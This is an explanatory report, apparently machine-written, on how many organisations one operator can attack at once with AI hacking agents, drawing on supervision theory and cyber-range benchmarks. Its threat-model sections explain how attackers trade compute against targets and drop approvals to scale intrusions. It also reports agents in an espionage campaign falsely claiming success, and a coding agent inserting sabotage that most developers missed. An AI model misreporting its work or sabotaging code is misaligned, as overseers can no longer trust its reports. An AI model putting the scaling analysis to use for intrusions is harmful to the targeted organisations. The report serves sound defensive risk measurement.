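# Measuring how many targets one operator can attack at once with AI agents

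## What counts as attacking many targets at once

AI developers and government institutes test AI models for hacking ability, and most of their tests give one copy of a model one program or computer with a known weakness and score whether the model gets in. But a criminal or spy can start many copies of a model, point them at many organisations and check on them from time to time. The damage a model could do in the wrong hands depends heavily on how many organisations one person can break into this way, and how far into each. A success rate on a single target is not enough to work this out. A headline count of victims is not enough either, because people use words like "victim" for quite different things.

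### Agents, operators and the steps of an intrusion

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions, picks an action such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and picks the next action, until it finishes or its budget runs out. An agent instance is one running copy with its own task. The operator is the human who sets the goals and reviews or approves the work.

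An agent can also start other agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes the usual pattern, in which a lead agent breaks a job into parts, starts a sub-agent for each part and combines the results. Each sub-agent has its own context (the text the model can see), so the details of one part do not take up space needed for another. In Anthropic's testing, such systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure model use) as a single agent on equivalent work, and they often took longer overall. The main gain was thoroughness. Anthropic was writing about ordinary business and research tasks, so the figures may not carry over to hacking, but they are a reason not to assume that output grows in proportion to the number of agents.

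Attackers have adopted the same pattern. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which a lead agent split intrusions into small technical tasks for sub-agents and kept a separate context for each target.

Most of the security industry describes the steps of an intrusion using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It has 14 stages, which MITRE calls tactics. An attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares tools and servers (resource development), gets in (initial access) and runs code there (execution). Once inside, the attacker secures a way back (persistence), gains higher privileges (privilege escalation), hides from security software (defense evasion), steals passwords (credential access), maps the network (discovery) and spreads from machine to machine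 (lateral movement). The remaining tactics are gathering data (collection), keeping a remote channel open (command and control), copying the data out (exfiltration) and doing damage, such as encrypting files (impact). In real intrusions, attackers skip steps and go back to earlier ones.

ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do but is little help in measuring how many targets they attack. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts with low scores. The group stood out because its agents chained the steps together with little human input, a behaviour for which ATT&CK had no entry. The number of techniques an attacker uses is therefore a poor measure of scale.

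### Four arrangements behind one victim total

"AI agents attacked hundreds of victims" can describe at least four arrangements. Many agents may work together on a single target, with one mapping the network while another tests passwords. A single agent may work through a list of targets one at a time. Many agents may run in parallel, each with its own target. Or an agent may write a script that attacks a whole list without a model making decisions as it runs.

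An invented example shows how little the total reveals. Four operators each finish with 12 organisations on their list of victims:

| Arrangement | What happened | Organisations attacked | Break-ins | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents on one target | Eight agents break into a payroll company and copy the records of 11 client organisations | 1 | 1 | 24 hours |
| One agent, targets in turn | One agent spends half an hour on each organisation | 48 | 12 | 24 hours |
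| One agent per target | 48 agents spend half an hour on one organisation each | 48 | 12 | 30 minutes |
| One script against a list | An agent writes a script that tries one known weakness everywhere | 6,000 | 12 | A day of writing, then minutes |

If each operator had twice as many agents, the sixteen inside the payroll company might search it more thoroughly, but the operator would still have broken into only one company. The operator who assigns one agent per target would have 96 agents on 96 similar organisations and might reach 24 victims. The operator with the script would gain almost nothing, because the number of organisations with the weakness limits how many the script can reach.

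Running agents in parallel saves less time when each target also needs the operator's attention. Suppose the operator must spend five minutes on every target, to approve a step or check a claimed success. For 48 targets, that takes four hours. The lone agent working through its list has a modest delay of five minutes per target. The 48 parallel agents could have finished in half an hour, but they take four hours because they all have to wait for the same person. The next section covers the theory of how many agents an operator can keep busy under such conditions (the fan-out).

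Real campaigns mix the arrangements. GreyNoise, which records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, traced a campaign in August and September 2026 against PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker built a conventional tool that could handle many targets at once, then launched hundreds of agents the next day. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* focuses largely on the tooling in the same campaign, which the attacker repaired and reran in waves. GreyNoise's total of at least 440 compromised installations covers the whole operation, so dividing it by the number of agents would not give a success rate per agent.

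### Which stage, and which unit

These reports use "targeted" loosely. It can mean that an organisation's name was on a list, or that the attacker spent a week inside its network. Measuring these attacks therefore requires four separate counts: targets on the list; targets the attacker tried to break into; targets entered, where the attacker gained some access; and targets controlled, where the attacker could do more or less as they pleased. Stage counts are the numbers of targets that reached each of these stages, and any stages in between that the evidence lets us count.

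Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered an unusually clear set of figures from one agent's logs. A search service listed 25,209 exposed installations of one program in China. The agent sampled about 100 addresses, probed roughly 40, found three running a vulnerable version and entered none. Someone could accurately give the size of that run as 25,209 or zero, depending on whether they counted the installations listed or the installations entered.

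The distinction between stages of an attack can also get lost when others retell a case. Anthropic reported that the 2025 espionage campaign targeted roughly 30 entities and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign lists everything from reconnaissance to data theft as having taken place "at approximately 30 entities" and doesn't mention that only a handful of intrusions were confirmed. Someone who read only that entry would probably conclude that the agents had stolen data from all 30.

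Benchmarks have the same problem. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 vulnerable web services to explore at once, each hiding a "flag", a string of text that proves a successful break-in. The paper defines "entry-points resolved" as the number of targets solved within the budget, but four of the six models scored 40 out of 40 while submitting between 5 and 11 correct flags. Its discussion treats the figure as the number of targets the model interacted with, which would make it a count of attempts.

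The number of targets also depends on the unit counted. A host is one machine, and a software installation is one running copy of a program. A website may share a host with many others, and an organisation may own thousands of hosts, installations and websites. The 40 services in *CTFExplorer* ran on one virtual machine, so an agent that solved every one would have broken into 40 installations but only one host. One intrusion into an organisation, however, usually involves several hosts, because attackers often have to pass through multiple systems and accounts to reach their objective, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes in its description of lateral movement.

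The PaperCut campaign's 440 installations belonged to 395 identified organisations and some victims GreyNoise could not name. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) covers an attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, and Amazon's investigators saw clusters that pointed to several devices with one owner. The number of victims can exceed the number of break-ins by much more. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers breached one company that provides software over the internet and obtained the data of roughly 200 of its customers. A count of victims should include the company and those customers, but a measure of how many break-ins an operator can manage should count the case once. Firewalls, installations and customers are different units, so adding the figures from these three cases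 does not give a meaningful total.

A single report can also mix units. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets, three organisations that lost data and 11 endpoints (individual machines or program instances) on which the attacker ran commands. These counts cover both the agent's runs and the operator's manual work. The 11 endpoints could belong to anywhere from one to 11 organisations. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) repeats the first two counts but omits the endpoints.

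### Breadth, depth and throughput

Breadth is how many targets an attacker reaches, and depth is how far the intrusion goes in each. AWS rated the firewall attacker's operational scale "Broad" and post-exploitation depth "Shallow". The attacker had used AI to write scripts for mass scanning, and did take over the central account systems of several organisations, but mostly failed against better-defended networks and looked for weaker ones instead.

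Measuring how far an attacker got into a target requires a marker that different observers can recognise. For organisations that run on Windows, a common marker is domain administrator access, which means control of the accounts that govern the whole network. GreyNoise saw the PaperCut attacker reach it at 12 organisations, about 3% of the 395. In practice tests, the marker is often "root", which means full control of a single machine. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) followed agents in a contest with a 15-minute limit and found that success fell at each step, from first access, to reaching an ordinary user's files, to root. Its reported ranges correspond to 13, 6 and 1 successes in a sample of 46. With only one success at the last step, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 11%, and the time limit may have lowered it.

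Throughput is the number of targets (breadth) brought to a stated stage (depth) per unit of time, for a stated number of operators and agent instances. A figure that omits any of these can mislead. GreyNoise recorded 11 organisations entered in 26 seconds once the agents launched, which would be about 1,500 an hour if sustained. The agents entered 78 organisations in the first hour. Over the roughly 31 hours from launch to the last recorded entry, they entered 395 identified organisations, or about 13 an hour including idle time. These rates all measure entry; the agents gained domain administrator access at eight organisations in the first hour.

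### Why one target does not predict a hundred

A model that breaks into a test target 30% of the time will not necessarily give an operator 30 successes from 100 targets. One reason is that the operator's attention is limited, as the four-hour queue above suggests, and this problem gets worse when agents misreport their work. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign frequently overstated their findings, claiming for example to have obtained passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check each claimed result.

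Computing power also limits how many targets an operator can attack at once. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents by what they spent and found that success on offensive tasks rose steadily with the money spent on each task. A success rate therefore depends on the budget per target. Write p(b) for the chance of success when the operator spends b on one target. With a total budget B spread evenly over N targets, the expected number of successes is N × p(B/N), which can be far below N × p(B). If $1,000 buys a 60% chance at one target and $10 buys 3%, then spreading $1,000 over 100 targets yields three break-ins on average. Spending it all on one target would yield 0.6 on average, while multiplying the 60% rate by 100 targets would wrongly predict 60. Unit 42 thought its agent had narrowed 25,209 installations to about 100 to save on computing.

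What the hundred targets are like also matters. Test designers usually plant a flaw that an agent can exploit, but many targets on a list drawn from the internet have no such flaw, so part of the work is finding out which ones to skip. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that benchmarks built around a single flaw or a narrow attack path may overestimate how well agents would do in realistic engagements. *CTFExplorer* was designed to test how well agents choose targets as well as how well they break into them. The best of its six models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 11 of 40. Stronger models have come out since, so the score matters less than the test's design.

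Similarity between targets also affects how much the number of successful attacks varies. If 100 organisations are unrelated and an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding against each, the total will nearly always be between 20 and 40. If all 100 run the same program in the same configuration, there may instead be a 30% chance that the attack succeeds against all of them and a 70% chance that it succeeds against none. The average is 30 in both cases. A defender cannot tell which case applies from repeated trials on one test machine.

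Finally, detection depends on the whole campaign. Palo Alto Networks (2025) noted that the espionage campaign was "only observable in aggregate" because each request to the model could pass for routine technical work. The sustained activity gave the operators away, and Anthropic then banned their accounts as it found them. Each added target gives an AI provider more activity to observe. An operator who runs a downloadable model on rented machines avoids this scrutiny, but victims and sensor networks can still detect the attacks. Even a small risk per target accumulates, so a test that stops after one target shows little of the risk to a whole campaign. If each attempt carries an independent 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, an operator has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 targets undetected.

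## Theory: how many agents one operator can supervise

Early field robots often needed several people each. In the early 2000s, researchers began to study how many robots one person could run alone, a number they called the fan-out. Fan-out applies to anything that works unattended for a while and then needs a person, including AI agents. The robot experiments also show roughly where the formula for fan-out is inaccurate.

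### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably once the operator turns away. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the operator must then spend to get it going again. A robot that runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention uses 3 of every 15 minutes, a fifth of the operator's time, so one person can run five of them. In general:

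fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that has the operator's attention while the others run alone.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, so it includes any work the robot does while the operator is still attending to it. The two formulas agree if the robot works throughout the interaction, as a car does while its driver steers. If the robot is idle during the interaction, as a factory robot is during set-up, the second formula gives one fewer, because it counts only robots at work. An AI agent waiting for approval is usually idle, so a fan-out of 13 by the first formula means that 12 agents are working while the operator deals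 with one.

Interaction takes longer than typing a command because the operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what it was doing and decide what it should do next before giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grew. They thought the second was probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

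### How well the formula predicted performance

Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula on eight people searching simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. One type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, a second bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a route around nearby obstacles. All three types had the same controls, so if the formula was right, it should have implied the same interaction time for each. The implied times were close (3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference), although the average number of robots people kept active rose from 1.46 to 2.94 to 5.11. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept about nine of the planning robots active.

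The formula did worse when people could barely keep one robot going. On a smaller display that forced them to scroll, the simplest robots needed noticeably more interaction than the other two types, apparently because people steered them almost continuously. Olsen and Wood also tried measuring neglect time in advance by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this consistently overestimated it because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it. For the same reason, the time an AI agent runs in an unattended benchmark could overstate how long a nervous operator would leave it alone.

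The formula also assumes that an operator attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help (a "loss of situation awareness"). When twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones, the drones waited an average of 35 seconds for a busy operator and 264 seconds for one who hadn't noticed the problem. Including both kinds of waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

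Those percentages are changes in a prediction. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the experiment could not show how many a person can control. Only three people used each version of the software.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots to collect objects from a maze before it "blew up" after eight minutes. The number of objects collected rose up to six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots in the maze once they had six or more. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot mattered.

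None of the four prediction methods they compared consistently predicted that range. The original formula gave a higher fan-out when people had more robots during the measurement, and it reached the right range only with data from teams of six or eight robots. The version that included waiting time gave more consistent predictions, but they were too low. The main problem was that neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots attended to them often, while people with eight let each one run until it reached its goal. Interaction time hardly changed (it was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two), which is some evidence against the expectation that it grows with team size. But people with more robots were worse at picking the one that most needed help.

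Testing someone with two AI agents and extrapolating to 50 would probably be the same mistake. The formula is more useful for setting an upper limit and showing which of the two times matters more.

### The limit on tasks per hour

Fan-out is a number of agents, but the damage depends more on throughput, which the same two times also limit. Suppose each task takes an agent Ta hours of work alone and Th hours of the operator's time (the intervention time), during which the agent is idle. An agent then needs Ta + Th hours per task, so N agents can finish at most N / (Ta + Th) tasks an hour. The operator handles one task at a time, so can handle at most 1 / Th tasks an hour. Throughput cannot exceed the smaller of these two rates, which are equal when N = Ta / Th + 1, the fan-out formula.

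If each agent works alone for two hours per task and needs ten minutes of the operator's time, the operator can handle at most six tasks an hour, and needs 13 agents to reach that rate. If the agents make false claims and checking them raises the operator's time to 20 minutes per task, the maximum falls to three tasks an hour, and seven agents are enough to reach it.

| Agents | Most tasks per hour, 10 operator minutes each | Most tasks per hour, 20 operator minutes each |
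|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 13 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 26 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Doubling the intervention time halves the output with 13 agents but makes almost no difference with one, so a test with one agent would miss most of the lost output. The table counts all finished tasks, including failures. If one task in ten ends in a break-in, an operator who finishes six tasks an hour breaks into 0.6 targets an hour.

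Real operators will fall short of these figures because agents finish at uneven intervals, so sometimes four need attention at once and sometimes none do. *SARC* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, models this as a queue and notes that waits grow faster than linearly as operators approach full use. If requests arrive at random and average ten minutes, with lengths varying as such models usually assume, the average wait is 10 minutes for an operator who is busy half the time and 90 minutes for one who is busy 90% of the time. Under similar assumptions, the 13 agents in the example would finish about 5.1 tasks an hour, and the operator would need about 17 agents to get within 5% of the ceiling. People also tire, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level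 would limit the operator to about 4.2 tasks an hour, from nine agents.

Waiting matters less to an attacker than to a drone pilot. A drone that waits too long may fly into a threat, but an idle agent mostly just loses time, and a few spare agents can make up for that. The exception is an agent already inside a network, where every extra hour gives somebody another chance to notice it. Spare agents cannot make up for operator time lost to inattention, when an agent needs help and the operator is doing nothing.

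Near the ceiling, it can be worth using much more of the agents' time to save some of the operator's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person who can answer at most one question per period. An agent that finds missing information itself leaves more of that person's attention for the others, so whether it should ask depends on what they need. In the example, if an extra hour of searching per task halved the operator's time per task to five minutes, each agent would be slower, but the ceiling would double to 12 tasks an hour. The operator would need to run 37 agents to reach it.

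### The cost of checking false claims

False claims of success, like those in the 2025 espionage campaign, take more of the operator's time than reported failures, because an operator can ignore a failure but has to check a claimed success.

Suppose the operator spends four minutes assigning each task and 20 minutes checking each claimed success, and one task in ten really succeeds. If agents claim success on 30% of tasks, the average intervention time is 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 minutes. If they claim it on 80%, it is 20 minutes. A fully occupied operator gets 0.6 real successes an hour in the first case and 0.3 in the second, even though the agents break in on the same share of tasks. A benchmark that checks every result automatically would give both sets of agents the same score.

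Other uses of agents provide some evidence of this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each review took equally long, reviewing the first system's work would take about a third longer. A plausible reason is that the first system's wrong answers were harder to identify.

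*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model to show that AI help can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the wait. This can happen when most checks become quick but a few become very slow, because one slow check can hold up every other agent. For instance, suppose 4.2 tasks an hour arrive at random. If each needs exactly ten minutes, the standard formula gives an average wait of about 12 minutes. If nine in ten need four minutes and the tenth needs an hour, the average time per task falls to 9.6 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 40 minutes.

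Operators can also check less carefully, and many do so without fully intending to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they review by reflex. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. An attacker may accept careless checking because mistakes usually just waste time on false leads. But it also makes the attacker's own list of victims less reliable, and investigators sometimes have little else to use when counting victims.

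### Evidence from people supervising coding agents

The best recent evidence on one person running several AI agents comes from software development. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three sessions. The developers' maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one who had sent small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. All 14 said that keeping track of the sessions took real effort, and several had found agents sitting idle because they had missed an agent's question, much as the drone operators had.

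They then built a planning and monitoring tool and tried it on 16 developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work. Each had 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six others without it. With the tool, the average peak rose from 2.31 agents to 3.25, and tasks completed per minute rose by 63%. The participants did not feel significantly more in control. Some tasks depended on each other or changed the same file, so no more than four could run at once without conflicts. The experiment therefore could not have shown a much higher fan-out. It also left out reviewing and merging the code, which would have taken more of the developers' time in real work.

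Usage records give lower figures still. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven of the research organisation's staff. The heaviest parallel user had an average of about 2.3 main agents running when any were active, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. People who ran more agents appeared to save more time, but METR could not establish that the extra agents were the cause, because those people may, for example, have used the extra agents for less valuable work.

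Coding agents stop often, which is one reason for the low numbers. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work by its coding agent lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked something or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If each stretch took ten minutes of the operator's attention, agents that worked alone for 45 minutes would give a fan-out of 5.5, and agents that worked alone for 45 seconds would give barely more than one. These measurements predate the models released later in 2026, and they come from people who were mostly at the keyboard.

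Two differences between software development and hacking suggest that attackers could run more agents than developers do, at least for shallow intrusions. The developers' agents often worked on the same code and could undo each other's work, whereas intrusions into unrelated organisations don't interfere with each other. Developers also have to fix mediocre results, while an attacker with a long list of targets can drop a difficult one and move on. The developer with 20 small, isolated jobs is probably the closest parallel to an attacker.

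Other differences point the opposite way. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave agents fairly small tasks that were easy to review afterwards, and most worked at well-resourced companies where computing costs hardly mattered to them. An intrusion that goes deep into a network is longer and less predictable, and a careless step can alert the defenders. So two to four agents fairly describes what developers did in early 2026, but it is a poor guide to an attacker's maximum. A better estimate would need both times from a real campaign, and these have to be rough guesses even for the campaigns that AI companies describe from their usage logs.

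### When the operator no longer approves each task

An operator who lets agents act without approval removes most of the intervention time, and with it the limit on how many agents one person can run. In the PaperCut campaign, agents entered 78 organisations in the first hour. One person would have had 46 seconds for each, too little to review an intrusion properly.

Throughput then depends on the number of agents divided by the time each task takes. A hundred agents that need two hours per task can finish 50 tasks an hour, compared with six for the operator who spends ten minutes on each. The operator's budget for computing power also limits throughput, as do AI providers' rate limits, which cap how much one account can use in a given time. If an account's limit supports only 30 agents, the other 70 wait. Suitable targets may also run out. At 50 an hour, a list of 400 lasts eight hours.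 Olsen and Wood saw the same effect in their mazes, where people used fewer robots as fewer targets remained. They called it task saturation.

Extra speed helps the attacker if detection limits how long a campaign can last, but not if it limits the number of attempts. At a 1% risk of exposure per attempt, the attacker gets about 100 attempts on average, whether they take two hours or two weeks. If defenders instead need 24 hours from the start of the campaign to understand it and respond, an attacker making six attempts an hour gets 144, and one making 50 an hour gets 1,200.

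Some operators will stop approving attempts but still want to decide what to steal or whom to extort after each success. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success needs ten minutes of the operator's time, about 120 agents could make 60 attempts an hour before the operator fell behind. That is ten times as many attempts, and ten times as many organisations entered, as when every task needed ten minutes. The operator can still follow up only six successes an hour, so automating the break-ins alone increases breadth but leaves depth limited by how fast a person can work.

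Experienced users of coding agents often stop approving individual actions, but they keep watching. Anthropic found that new users let its agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's stretches of work that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Noticing problems takes attention that a log of approvals doesn't record, and that attention may be substantial, as it was for the drone operators who only had to veto actions.

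### Shared weaknesses and the spread of results

The throughput limit gives an average rate. How much wider similar targets make the spread around that average depends on the correlation r, which measures how closely the outcomes at two targets go together: it is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Suppose an attacker tries N targets, each with the same chance of success p, and every pair has correlation r. Then:

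average number of successes = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The first part of the variance, Np(1 − p), is what the variance would be if the N targets were unrelated. The bracket adds the effect of the pairs, because each target has N − 1 others that tend to succeed or fail along with it. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average.

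With 30 targets and a 10% chance of success at each, the average is three successes, however correlated the outcomes are. The standard deviation is about 1.6 if the outcomes are uncorrelated, doubles to 3.2 at a modest correlation of 0.1, and reaches 6.5 at a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if there were an even chance that all 30 organisations ran the same version of a program, so that the attacker would get into all of them or none, and an even chance that they were unrelated. The attacker would then have a 47% chance of getting into none of them, compared with 4% for unrelated targets, and a 5% chance of getting into all 30, which would otherwise almost never happen. Other patterns with the same correlation give different odds, so defenders can't tell from the standard deviation alone how bad the worst case is.

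Shared software is the obvious source of correlation, but the agents can add to it. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and if they all run through one account, a ban stops them all at once. With a standard deviation more than twice the average, the same attacker using the same agents could have 20 victims in one campaign and none in another. One campaign's total is therefore weak evidence about the next, and the same formula affects how many targets a test would need to sample.

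Correlation also lengthens the operator's queue. If each success takes ten minutes to follow up, three take half an hour, but thirty at once take five hours. For most of that time, the agents inside those networks are waiting for instructions, and the defenders have a chance to find them.

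## Laboratory tests with one target at a time

The supervision formulas predict throughput from three figures: an agent's success rate, how long it works alone, and how many minutes of the operator's time it uses. Controlled tests give fairly good estimates of the success rate, and some also give working times. But they usually leave out the operator, because their designers want to know what a model can do without help.

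### Repeated attacks on one simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built two widely cited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 hosts in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The other range, "Cooling Tower", involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

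In both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, which is the point where many campaign counts stop. The score is the number of steps completed and measures how far the agent gets inside one organisation, so an agent that completes 22 steps has still attacked only one target.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version then solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's rise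 from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, although the first completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder AISI range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

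If the single-target results held at scale, a hundred copies of GPT-6.2 Astra, each needing 15.4 hours per network, would take over about 6.5 such networks an hour at $168 each. An operator who spent ten minutes on each success could follow up only six an hour, slightly fewer than the agents would produce.

But the multiplication is only valid if all hundred companies are as easy for the model to attack as Zero Energy and nobody interferes. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The Last Ones has no active defenders either, and agents are not penalised for setting off alerts there. An operator attacking a hundred real companies would have to expect some of them to notice.

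### What larger budgets change

AISI let the strongest models of spring 2026 use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten runs on The Last Ones. Several older models had 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five that went on to 100 million, so their averages beyond 10 million are less certain. Models kept completing more steps up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would get further with more. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

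AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports results on narrower tasks, each of which tests a particular hacking skill. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of what a model can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend publishing success rates over a range of budgets instead of a single score.

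An attacker with a long list of targets may still do better with a small token budget for each. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At those rates, 50 million tokens yield an average of 0.3 break-ins if used on one target and 1.25 if spread evenly over 25 similar ones. Spreading works only if attacks with small budgets sometimes succeed. For a long intrusion like The Last Ones, 2 million tokens may never be enough.

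AISI and the security company Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, it first fell as they allowed longer runs, because more runs succeeded. It then rose, because the extra tokens mostly went to runs that were already stuck. An attacker with plenty of similar targets would get the most break-ins for the money by limiting runs to the length with the lowest cost per success.

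Cost per success is a better measure of throughput than the success rate, but it includes only computing costs, not the operator's time. If the operator spends four minutes assigning each target, each break-in takes an average of 80 minutes of assigning at a 5% success rate and about 13 minutes at 30%. An operator who is short of time rather than money should therefore give each agent a larger budget than the one with the lowest cost per success, but how much larger cannot be worked out from a test that records only tokens.

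### Many hosts inside one organisation

Some benchmarks have far more hosts than The Last Ones. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. The paper counts a run as a success if the agent captures any critical asset, such as a key file or control of an important host. It also measures the share of critical assets captured and how reliably runs succeed.

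The researchers' own system, Incalmo, succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best existing system succeeded in three. Incalmo's language model picks tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, and conventional software carries them out. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

One network is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers took data from 48 databases. In Singer and colleagues' example, Incalmo goes through all 48, but this is still one break-in at one company. The planning model can also write code that attacks several hosts at once, which speeds up the attack within that network.

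Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that this division of labour hides a common way for agents to fail, by getting individual commands wrong. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure the model, but it matters less for estimating what an attacker could do, since attackers can also build or buy conventional tools, as the PaperCut attacker did. The bigger limitation for that estimate is that MHBench uses only known weaknesses and Incalmo's design doesn't account for defenders.

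*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added some of that opposition. Its benchmark has 156 hosts in eight networks of 15 to 23 hosts each, and 113 of the hosts are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots (fake systems that reveal intruders), and a few have an AI agent as the defender. The attacking agent receives only the address of the entry point and has two hours to take over as many hosts as it can. Each attempt runs on its own isolated copy of the network.

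The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of these tasks in an average attempt. Agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. An attacker with a long list of organisations faces the same problem on a larger scale. The agents also kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in logs, which could expose the whole operation in a real campaign.

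The benchmark leaves out attacks on Windows domains, so its results cannot be compared directly with counts of domain administrator access from real campaigns. A separate part covers 15 web applications with 110 weaknesses, and the agent starts outside. The same system found an average of 16.1% of these weaknesses per attempt. This part is closer to the entry stage, but each application is again a separate task.

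| Test | Hosts | Are the targets independent? | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 in one network | No, the steps form a chain | Steps completed in a run |
| MHBench | 22 to 50 in each of 40 networks | The networks are, but hosts within one are not | Critical assets captured, and how reliably |
| AgentCyberRange, network part | 156 in eight networks | The networks are, but hosts within one are not | Hosts compromised in each network |
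| Attack-and-defence contest | Two identical machines per match | No, each team defends one and attacks the other | Points per team |

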